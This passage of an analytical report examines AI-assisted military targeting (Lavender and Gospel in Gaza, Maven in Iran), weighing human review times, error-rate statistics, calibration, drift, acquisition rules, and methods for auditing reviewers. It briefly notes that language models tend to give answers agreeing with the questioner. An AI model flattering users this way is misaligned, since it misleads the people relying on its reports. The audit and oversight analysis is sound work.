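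The check, now famous for taking 20 seconds, would have been weak at any length. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to someone else, such as a son or an older brother. Listening for a male voice would not expose that error. B.'s workload at this stage does not explain his speed either, since even 60 targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. He was quick because the procedure required so little, and he might not have learned whose phone it was from ten more minutes with the same recording.

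In the original investigation, the figure is one officer's description of his own work, but +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* and Human Rights Watch both attribute it to more than one officer. One person's account does not establish an average, though the figure may well have been typical.

If the sample behind the reported 10 per cent error rate contained 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, which is precise enough to be useful. But the rate may not apply at other thresholds, and a lower threshold would probably bring in more people with no real connection to the armed groups. The rate also depended on who counted as a member. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider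 militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they counted some civilians as correct identifications. If the 10 per cent rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were marked in error, though not everyone on the list was necessarily struck.

Some of the officers defended the policy. One argued that in war nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army has to accept the errors. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grief distorts judgment, but the army could have kept asking for cross-checked evidence and struck fewer people.

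### The denial and a later account

The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. An analyst must examine any suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. Under these rules, no tool can be the only basis for choosing a target.

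The statement describes procedures but gives no review times or rejection rates. It refers to the regulations "in force", which may differ from what staff followed in October 2023. Both accounts could be partly true if units departed from the written rules, but they contradict each other on whether the army authorised staff to skip the analyst's examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two sides, suggests that the tools could work like a specialised search engine if enough analysts then examined each of the 37,000 people. The dispute is therefore mainly about what happened after the tools flagged someone.

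The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Its report drew on internal documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Even a three-minute review is nine times as long as B.'s, and five hours is enough for a serious investigation.

The Post's sources nevertheless support much of what +972 Magazine reported. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

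These accounts can all be true if practice varied between units, weeks and kinds of target. It is unclear how long the loosest rule lasted. One of the six officers said the mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that for many months the only supervision, apart from limits on civilian deaths, was a check that the target was male.

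According to the Post, the intelligence reports that senior commanders received did not distinguish an algorithm's predictions from those of a human source. Analysts could click through to see the basis for a prediction, but commanders, who had more authority to refuse, could not tell which reports to treat with extra doubt.

A soldier described another simplification to the Post. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings, his unit estimated how many people remained in a district by counting the mobile phones connected to a nearby tower, and divided this by the usual population. The system showed a green light for a building with an estimated occupancy of 25 per cent or less, and the case could then go to a commander. The formula did not count children without phones, or people whose phones were switched off or out of power. Anyone who relied on the green light could therefore weigh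 civilian harm conscientiously but with a wrong estimate of how many people were there.

Evidence also points to pressure to approve targets. B. said that superiors shouted at staff to bring more targets. The Post reports that Unit 8200 removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and that low-level analysts lost some of their freedom to take warnings directly to senior commanders. None of this proves that anyone suffered for rejecting a particular target, but a junior officer would have had reason to hesitate before rejecting one.

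### Counting the minutes

Review time cannot show whether a check was any good, but a very short one can show that it was not. The average is easy to calculate:

time per decision = people deciding × time on duty ÷ number of decisions.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines the Army corps that used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. It reports that Army leaders hoped firing units would eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. The study does not say that 20 people would make all 1,000 decisions, but if they did, and had no other work, they could spend 72 seconds on each. Ten-minute checks at the same rate would require about 167 people.

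An average doesn't show how people divide their time. Twenty people reviewing 1,000 nominations an hour have an average of 72 seconds for each. If they dismissed 900 poor nominations after 30 seconds each, they would have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. If two people had to examine every nomination separately, the average would fall to 36 seconds per person.

In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Even at the first day's pace, human approval could have been more than a rubber stamp. If 20 people were on duty at all times, which would take about 60 staff in three shifts, one of them could have spent nearly 29 minutes on each target.

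| Case | Decisions | People on duty | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven goal, with the exercise's staff | 1,000 in an hour | 20 | 72 seconds |
| Maven goal, with ten-minute checks | 1,000 in an hour | 167 | 10 minutes |
| Iran, first day | 1,000 in 24 hours | 20 (assumed) | 29 minutes |
| Iran, first day, if reviewers rejected nine nominations in ten | 10,000 in 24 hours | 20 (assumed) | 3 minutes |
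| Iran, first 38 days | 13,000 in 38 days | 20 (assumed) | 84 minutes |

The assumption about rejections matters a lot because a strike count includes only the nominations that reviewers approved. If they rejected more, they had to review more nominations to reach the same number of strikes. However, planners probably selected many of the first day's targets well before the war and could have studied them for weeks.

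Strike counts from Gaza are no more conclusive. According to the Post, the Israeli military announced on 2 November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 440 a day since the war began. The centre that produced targets had about 300 soldiers. If 100 of them each spent an eight-hour shift on vetting each day, they would have averaged almost two hours per target, but some targets could have received five hours and others 20 seconds.

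Statements about speed are also easy to misread. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports Admiral Cooper's statement that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but a process can become faster without anyone thinking less. In an example from the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, AI reduced the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Getting a warning sooner doesn't reduce the pilot's role in judging what to do, and may leave more time for that judgment.

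Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, is more worried. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets, but he gave no figure. Outsiders can't test his claim using the published strike totals, because these don't show how many nominations reached reviewers, how many people examined them, how long they spent, or what evidence they had.

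### Haste as a choice

Attackers must take feasible precautions, which a treaty cited by Human Rights Watch defines as those that are practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lack of time is one such circumstance, so the law could not require the captain of the Vincennes, for example, to investigate for an hour.

Human Rights Watch argues that a military that adopts AI to strike faster cannot use the time pressure it has created to excuse missing precautions. Otherwise, a military could weaken its own legal duties by buying faster software and setting a faster schedule.

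This argument is strongest when the attacker alone sets the deadline, as with a building that has stood in one place for years and will usually be there tomorrow. It is weaker for a mobile launcher that may fire or drive away within minutes.

A surprise attack is harder to classify. Commanders may want to hit 1,000 targets in a day because the enemy would disperse or shoot back if they took a week. They chose to hurry, but for a military reason, and the treaty definition takes military considerations into account. Still, the attacker usually also chooses the date and can do much of the checking beforehand. On this point Human Rights Watch cites a law journal article and no court judgment, so its position is an interpretation that a military lawyer could contest.

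A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, suggests moving human judgment to a point where people have full information and no time pressure, so that the whole decision isn't left to the last few seconds. This could have worked for much of what Lavender did. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, which left little time, but staff could have examined days earlier whether he was a militant.

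Early checks go out of date, however. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the target was sometimes not in the house when the bomb hit, because nobody had verified his location in real time. O'Connor summarises press reports that outdated intelligence was one cause of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Reviewers therefore need to establish early what a target is, and check again shortly before the strike whether it has changed and who is nearby.

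### Whether AI frees time for judgment

Supporters of these systems reply that AI gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and about 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS. If a target took 100 minutes of work and software cut the collecting from 97 minutes to ten, analysts could increase their analysis from three minutes to 30 and still finish in 40.

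AI may also bring in evidence that nobody would otherwise have seen. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. The IDF says its tools let people concentrate on assessment and verification.

Commanders can also use the saved time to process more targets. In the example based on Cukor's figures, they could keep the analysis at three minutes per target and process nearly eight targets in the original 100 minutes. Each target would get as much thought as before, but the number of mistakes would rise with the number of targets unless the software also made the nominations more accurate.

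Reporting from Gaza suggests that commanders there prioritized the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that Gospel generated 100 a day once it was running. The army also relaxed its rule requiring two human-derived sources, although better tools should have made the rule easier to keep. One person familiar with the work told the Post that halving the intelligence work was acceptable in wartime, but that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

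Küsters and Conradie go further and argue that the available evidence points to AI-enabled targeting increasing civilian harm. The evidence from Gaza is not enough to establish this by itself. According to +972 Magazine, the army also permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and preferred to strike suspects at home. Both policies would have raised the death toll with any method of finding targets. Automation did not require these policies, though it may have made them practical on a large scale.

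Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that speed could also save lives by ending wars sooner. Iran is so far a poor example. O'Connor reports that the fighting was continuing nearly nine months after the first strikes, although Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that US forces had mostly run out of designated targets. In Gaza, B. said, a shortage of targets led staff to lower the threshold. It is not publicly known whether American officers came under similar pressure.

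Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine makes the decision matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster. A military could test the claim about freed time by comparing how often approvals proved wrong and how long reviewers spent on them before and after it adopted the software.

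## Auditing the system's technical performance

Comparing wrong approvals before and after a military adopts AI requires knowing how often the software is wrong. A technical audit measures this separately from anything reviewers do. Auditors run the software on objects whose identity they already know and count its mistakes.

Militaries do similar work under the name TEVV, which stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Testers run the system and record what it does, and evaluators judge whether the results are good enough for the mission. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, while validation means checking that it works for its users in the conditions they face. A model that labels trucks in the desert as accurately as its contract requires would pass verification but could fail validation if the unit is going to a jungle.

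### Why a good detector can produce mostly false targets

Software that looks for military objects can flag a civilian object as military (a false positive), such as by labelling a water tanker as a fuel truck, or miss a military object (a false negative). Its recall is the share of military objects it finds, and its precision is the share of flagged objects that are military.

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles in a city, and 20 of them are military. The software detects 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore makes 18 correct nominations and 49 false ones, a precision of only 27 per cent. Most of the nominations are wrong because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of errors. In general,

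precision = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*),

where *b* is the base rate (the share of all objects that are military), *r* is recall and *f* is the share of civilian objects wrongly flagged. The same software gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Military vehicles in 1,000 | Correct nominations | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
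| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A supplier that tests its model on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles could honestly report a precision of 95 per cent, even though its precision in the city would be 27 per cent. To reach 90 per cent there with the same recall, the model could wrongly flag no more than two of the 980 civilian vehicles.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the city, the software is right about 949 of the 1,000 vehicles, so it is 95 per cent accurate, but software that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate.

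Changing the score at which the software flags an object usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A stricter threshold might cut the false nominations from 49 to ten but find only 14 of the 20 military vehicles. Auditors therefore have to test the threshold that units actually use, which in Lavender's case reportedly changed with the demand for targets. Israeli army staff reportedly checked a sample of the people Lavender had selected. That check could estimate the system's precision, but not how many militants it had missed.

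The dangerous error in software that looks for civilians is a false negative, in which it fails to detect someone who is there. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) argues that evaluators should test how well targeting systems identify civilian presence, as well as their technical accuracy. AI could also save lives by detecting civilians sooner than analysts do. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, describes a shepherd who walked into view just before a planned drone strike. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, and Maven later detected him in the same video in under a second. Auditors could run the same comparison on hundreds of clips to estimate a detection rate, which a single clip can't establish.

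### Confidence, conditions and deception

Many systems attach a confidence score to each label. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 90 per cent are correct. Auditors can check this by grouping labels with similar scores and counting how many were correct. If only 70 of every 100 labels with a score of 90 per cent were correct, the scores are too high, and officers who trust them will approve too many targets.

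A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration. Suppose a model learned its scores from a collection in which half the vehicles were military, and nine in ten vehicles scoring 90 per cent were military. In the city, civilian vehicles are 49 times as common as military ones. For every nine military vehicles with that score there would be 49 civilian ones instead of one, so only about 16 per cent of the vehicles with that score would be military. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) says that the US military and intelligence agencies have little doctrine on handling confidence scores. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery and runs Maven's image-recognition work.

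Performance also varies with terrain and weather. According to The Economist's review, models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Auditors need separate results for each condition because an average can hide such a failure. For example, a model that is right on 90 per cent of 950 clear-weather pictures and 30 per cent of 50 snowy ones scores 87 per cent overall.

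Measuring performance separately for each set of conditions takes a lot of data. If software finds 18 of 20 tanks in snow, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, auditors would have to show it about 300 of them without an error. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three sensors make 60 combinations, which would require about 18,000 vehicles. Auditors can seldom rely on mathematical proof instead, because the formal methods that engineers use to verify other systems are hard to apply to AI. AI testing relies mainly on simulations and field trials. Human Rights Watch says these can give only a partial picture, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

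Auditors know where every vehicle is on a test range, but in a war they have to find out afterwards what was there. The objects that the software flagged are the easiest to check. To estimate what it missed, auditors also have to search a random sample of the images in which it flagged nothing.

Software can make errors when its training images no longer match current equipment. In Ukraine, Maven's models had trouble recognizing Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Information about a particular place can also be out of date, as it reportedly was before the Minab strike. Software might correctly match a building to a database entry that lists it as a barracks, even though the building has since become a school. A test of image recognition would not reveal that error, so auditors would also have to check when someone last confirmed the entries in a sample of the database.

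Ordinary tests measure accidental mistakes, but an enemy tries to cause them. Soldiers who learn that a certain kind of netting hides a launcher from the software will put it on every launcher, and cheap dummies can fill a reviewer's queue with false targets. Pierson notes that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson adds that adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. Test ranges need more replica vehicles with realistic camouflage and decoys, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E).

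### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The public evidence on Maven's accuracy is thin and mostly old. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that the image model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its first combat trial, which began in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The two figures may describe different versions or places, but both could be true of the same model, since overall accuracy can be high while precision is low. Early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software identified trees as people.

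In the most widely quoted test, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its score fell to 30 per cent in snow. Just Security, which reports these figures, dates them only to early testing of the Maven Smart System. The figures don't include false positives, so they don't show how many of the vehicles Maven identified as tanks were tanks. They also don't include the analysts' score in snow.

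Snow was a problem again when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that the algorithms were not yet adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that American staff gathered more satellite images and had suppliers retrain the models overnight. According to The Economist's review, Maven's team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine.

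Counting false detections per square kilometre is sensible for satellite images, because nobody can count every object in a landscape that isn't a tank. At ten per square kilometre, a search of an area ten kilometres by ten would produce 1,000 false detections. Fewer would become false nominations, because analysts discard many detections before anyone nominates a target. Calculating precision would also require the number of correct detections in the same area.

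Image recognition has improved since these tests, so the 60 per cent figure should not be quoted as a description of Maven in 2026. Pierson calls the technology mature and argues that the main barriers to using it are institutional. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but an auditor would need accuracy figures for particular objects in particular conditions. Even for image recognition, officials publicise speed more often than accuracy. The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* quotes NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as saying that the best measure of the agency's year was how quickly it ran images through its models. The time this took had improved by 80 per cent. No comparable accuracy figures appear to be public for the version that US forces used in Iran.

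### Why a certificate goes out of date

The Army corps that helped develop the Maven Smart System worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, with software from at least 21 companies. Probasco describes how soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and developers quickly improved it. But with cycles that short, a certificate could be four versions out of date after a year. An update that improves performance in snow may also worsen it in the desert. After each update, auditors would need to repeat their old tests to see whether anything had got worse, and add new cases that the supplier had not seen.

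A model can also get worse without any change to its software because the things it has to recognise have changed, which engineers call drift. Pierson complains that approval processes freeze models and so prevent the rapid updates they need. With one-off certification, the military must either keep an ageing model or use an uncertified new one. A short test after every update, and a full audit after any major change to the model or where it is used, would avoid much of this problem.

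NGA has started to accredit imagery models using a standard "model card", a short document that typically describes what a model is for and how well it performs. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that the agency had accredited two models so far, one of them from Maven. A card is useful only while it describes the model that analysts are using.

Secrecy makes repeated testing harder. According to Pierson, classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt. Outside auditors would face the same obstacle unless they had clearances and a right to the data. Keeping the test images secret from the supplier helps, however, because it prevents the supplier from tuning its model to them.

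Language models need a different kind of test because a summary, unlike the identification of a vehicle as a tank, can mix true statements with false ones and leave out the most important intercept. Auditors have to check each statement against its source and then look for omissions. They also need to repeat questions, because the answers can vary, and to word some of them misleadingly, because, as Manson told Bateman, such models tend to give answers that agree with the questioner. One safeguard is to make a model check its answer before a user sees it. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) of NPR that she had heard claims that such errors can be controlled rather well, but that this "needs to be continually tested".

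Auditors would also have to establish which language models they were testing, and a certificate for Maven would mean little unless it named them. Maven did not rely on Claude alone. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. Just Security reports that those workflows helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

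### What the Pentagon's buying rules require

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which lets programs deliver in small, frequent releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway's rules tell officials enough to buy AI safely. They worked through the planning documents required for a hypothetical program that combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They did the same for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The comparison helps separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules.

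Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. The flight planner generally had enough guidance. For the targeting program, they rated only the guidance on testing as explicit, and only when officials read the core rules together with separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. An official who overlooked that separate guidance might test the AI as if it were ordinary software. They rated the guidance on the other four concerns, including data, security and human oversight, as partial.

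No dedicated planning document covers human oversight. The Pentagon has ethical principles and a strategy for responsible AI, which set expectations about accountability and human control. But the core instruction contains no fixed step before development begins at which someone must verify that the system allows meaningful oversight. A program could therefore complete its required paperwork without specifying how an operator would override the software or recognise that it was in a situation it could not handle.

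The study also found no clear triggers for retraining or reauthorising a model when its performance drifts. Lugo and Davis warn that officials may treat a major change to a model as a routine software update. The rules do not clearly require a record linking each release to the data, model and settings behind it. Without that record, investigators might be unable to tell whether a bad target nomination came from faulty code, corrupted training data or a compromised model from a supplier.

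These findings are about written rules. The program was fictional, the analysis stopped at the planning stage, and one author with experience of defence acquisition made all the ratings. The rules allow an office to write its own oversight plan, and a well-run office could do so. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the rules leave oversight planning to individual offices than that any real targeting system lacks proper controls.

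### "No worse than a human" as a pass mark

Testers also need to decide what result is good enough. Several bills introduced in the US Senate in 2026 would require testing of military AI, but Just Security finds that they offer little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* is more specific. It would require that the system's chance of misidentifying a target or taking an unintended action not exceed "the documented error rate of trained human operators" doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions. This standard would apply only when the defence secretary waives the bill's limits on autonomous weapons, so it would not cover software like Maven that recommends targets to people. The same test could be applied to such software, though, and the idea behind it is popular. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team told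 Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

Comparing software with human analysts is better than demanding perfection. If analysts miss 16 per cent of tanks and the software misses 10, rejecting the software leaves the military with the worse option. Pierson argues that people often hold AI systems to a higher standard than human analysts, expecting them to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation all at once. Software can still fail the human benchmark, as Maven would have in the early tank test.

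However, a single error rate does not show which kinds of mistakes the software makes. Suppose analysts examining the 1,000 vehicles in the city miss ten of the 20 military ones and wrongly flag ten civilian ones, while the software misses one military vehicle and wrongly flags 19 civilian ones. Both make 20 mistakes, so the software passes even though it flags almost twice as many civilian vehicles.

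The benchmark also doesn't account for volume. With language models, Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to Manson in GZERO Media (2026). If one in 20 targets were wrong at both volumes, wrong targets would rise from 50 a day to 250, and the software would still pass. Its mistakes may also be less independent than those of analysts, who tend to make different mistakes and can catch one another's, because a flaw in one model recurs in every unit that uses it.

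Testing software against human analysts under "equivalent conditions" can lower the standard the software has to meet. If commanders allow analysts only 20 seconds per target, the analysts will make more mistakes and the software will pass more easily. A fairer comparison would also include analysts with the time and information they need to do the job properly.

The harm from a mistake varies by place as well. Manson told Bateman that the US military expects to accept more risk of error in a Pacific naval war than in a city, reasoning that civilian ships would have had time to leave. Software acceptable at sea could be unacceptable in a city, even if it matched human performance in both.

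Finally, matching average human performance may not satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. If a second sensor would halve the software's errors at little cost, matching the analysts' error rate would not justify leaving it out. Human performance works better as a minimum standard. Auditors could set separate limits for false positives and missed targets in each setting, and tighten the limit on false positives as the number of target nominations grows.

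## Auditing how people use the system's outputs

A technical audit measures how often the software is wrong, but whether its wrong nominations become strikes depends on the people who review them. A second audit therefore has to examine the reviewers' decisions.

People who are free to reject an AI's advice can still end up less accurate than the AI alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Their final answers were right only 62 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on how much of the AI's working they could see. The paper also cites an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

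Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the same problem affects armed forces. Bode warns that combining people and machines creates new weaknesses, which nobody can find by studying the two separately. Military planners, however, tend to list what each does well and then divide the work accordingly.

### Four outcomes

A review can end in four ways, depending on whether the nomination was right and whether the reviewer approved it. Here, a nomination is right if the software labelled the target correctly, although a strike on it could still be unlawful for other reasons.

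| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination is right | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected, so a real target escapes |
| Nomination is wrong | Wrong advice followed, so a strike may hit civilians | Wrong advice rejected, so the reviewer has caught an error |

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and reject 50. Their approval rate is 95 per cent whichever 50 they reject, but they could approve anywhere from 50 to 100 of the wrong nominations.

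| Which 50 they reject | Right, approved | Right, rejected | Wrong, approved | Wrong, rejected | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong nominations | 900 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| A random 50 | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 10.0% |
| Only right nominations | 850 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 10.5% |

Reviewers who reject at random leave the error rate at 10 per cent, exactly where the software left it, and lose 45 real targets as well. In general, if *N* is the number of nominations, *W* the number that are wrong, *R* the number of rejections and *K* the number of wrong nominations that reviewers catch, then

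approval rate = (*N* − *R*) ÷ *N*

share of approved targets that are wrong = (*W* − *K*) ÷ (*N* − *R*).

The reviewers' skill affects *K*, which isn't part of the approval rate. Auditors therefore also need the catch rate, which is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct nominations that they reject. If reviewers rejected 5 per cent of nominations at random, both rates would be 5 per cent. Whenever the two rates are equal, review works no better than random rejection.

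*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. This is a fair reason to question how independent their judgment was, as the briefing does, but officers using an excellent system would also agree with it most of the time.

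Final accuracy can also mislead auditors. In the used-car experiment, people who saw the plainest display, which showed only the AI's overall advice, rejected 44 per cent of wrong advice and 32 per cent of right advice. The fullest display added separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, and people who saw it rejected 35 per cent of wrong advice and 23 per cent of right advice. Accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent because most of the advice was right and people accepted more of it. They were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. Across all the displays, the change in how often people rejected wrong advice was small enough to be due to chance, but there was no sign that they caught more errors.

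As in a technical test, overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake people make. In the example of 1,000 nominations, approving everything would be right 90 per cent of the time and rejecting some at random would be right only 86 per cent of the time, yet neither policy would protect civilians much. Analysts who reject a real target may get another chance at it, though a missile launcher may fire first. A wrong approval can kill people within minutes. Auditors should report the two kinds of mistake separately and let commanders and lawmakers decide how to weigh them.

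### Working through a sample of past decisions

Suppose the unit that watches the coast road has reviewed 1,000 nominations and rejected 50. A simple random sample of 200 would contain only about ten rejections, so the auditors take all 50 and add 150 of the 950 approvals, chosen at random.

Next, the auditors establish what each target was, using evidence that the reviewers didn't have, such as later imagery or reports from people on the ground. Whoever does this should not know what the reviewers decided, because that could influence the finding. The auditors then sort the cases into the four outcomes. If 15 of the 150 sampled approvals were wrong, the best estimate is that 10 per cent of all approvals were wrong, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 16 per cent.

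In many cases the auditors won't find out whether an approval was wrong. They should report these cases as unknown, because leaving them out can hide a serious problem. If 15 of the 150 approvals were wrong and the evidence on another 30 was inconclusive, the share of wrong approvals in the sample could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent.

Rejected nominations are especially hard to check because nobody strikes them, so there is no damage to assess afterwards. Suppose the auditors knew that 95 of the 950 approved targets were wrong but knew nothing about the 50 rejected ones. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong nominations that were rejected, would be zero if every rejected target was real and 34 per cent if every one was wrong. A military that investigates only its strikes can't narrow that range.

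The auditors should also find out what happened after each rejection. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes, and how often they referred cases upwards and reported near misses. If another officer approved the same water tanker an hour later on the same evidence, the analyst's rejection did not change the outcome.

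How quickly errors are found also matters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI companies' own research, proposes randomly sampling AI-generated work and recording how serious each defect was and how long it took someone to find it. In targeting, finding an error after ten minutes may be early enough to stop a strike, but a unit that takes a week on average to find errors is learning from its mistakes without preventing them.

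### Seeded errors

When auditors don't know which nominations were wrong, they can plant errors themselves. A seeded error is a known mistake placed among test cases to measure how often reviewers catch it. For the coast road, auditors could take old drone footage, label some water tankers as fuel trucks and mix these with correct nominations. Analysts would review them in an exercise, on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. The correct nominations are needed to detect a team that catches every seeded error by rejecting everything.

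A fairly small exercise can expose very poor review. If analysts catch a share *c* of such errors, and each case is independent, then

chance of missing all *n* errors = (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

Analysts who catch 5 per cent of errors would miss 60 in a row only 4.6 per cent of the time. So if the analysts miss all 60, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the catch rate is below about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of errors approximates this limit, so 30 misses in a row would give a limit of about 10 per cent.

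Exact comparisons take far more cases. If analysts catch 30 of the 60 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 37 and 63 per cent. To show reliably that a catch rate had fallen from 80 to 70 per cent, auditors would need nearly 300 seeded errors before the fall and as many after it. If 20 analysts share 60 errors, each gets only three, so auditors can learn something about the unit but almost nothing about any one person.

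Auditors also have to decide how often errors should appear in an exercise. TechDispatch notes that people become less vigilant when failures are rare, so an exercise in which half the nominations are wrong would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. At a realistic error rate of 10 per cent, a test with 60 errors requires 600 nominations. If each nomination takes ten minutes to review, 20 analysts need five hours each. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the test requires 6,000 nominations and 50 hours from each analyst. Auditors may then have to spread the exercise over months of routine training or accept a somewhat artificial error rate.

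Reviewers may also find planted errors easier to spot than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an article on software security, recommends measuring a reviewer's misses separately on independently planted flaws and on flaws the machine produced. If analysts miss 20 per cent of planted errors but 60 per cent of the software's own, they miss real errors three times as often as the planted ones suggest. Such a gap would probably arise because images that fool the software also fool people. Auditors should therefore include the software's known past mistakes in their tests. The article also advises changing test sets regularly and keeping them secret, as in technical tests.

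Airports already do something similar during real X-ray screening. In a method called Threat Image Projection, software inserts images of fictional threats into the scans at unpredictable moments, and screeners get immediate feedback on whether they noticed them. TechDispatch recommends this method to keep people alert.

Auditors must never insert false nominations into live targeting. If an analyst missed one, it could lead to a real strike. Airport screeners can be tested this way on the job because missing a fictional knife endangers nobody. Labelling the nomination as a test in a hidden field would not be safe enough, because targeting staff copy information between lists and systems, and the label could get lost. Analysts who knew that some live nominations were tests might also mistake a real one for a test. The airport method belongs in training, where the feedback could be just as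 useful.

### Separating bias from bad working conditions

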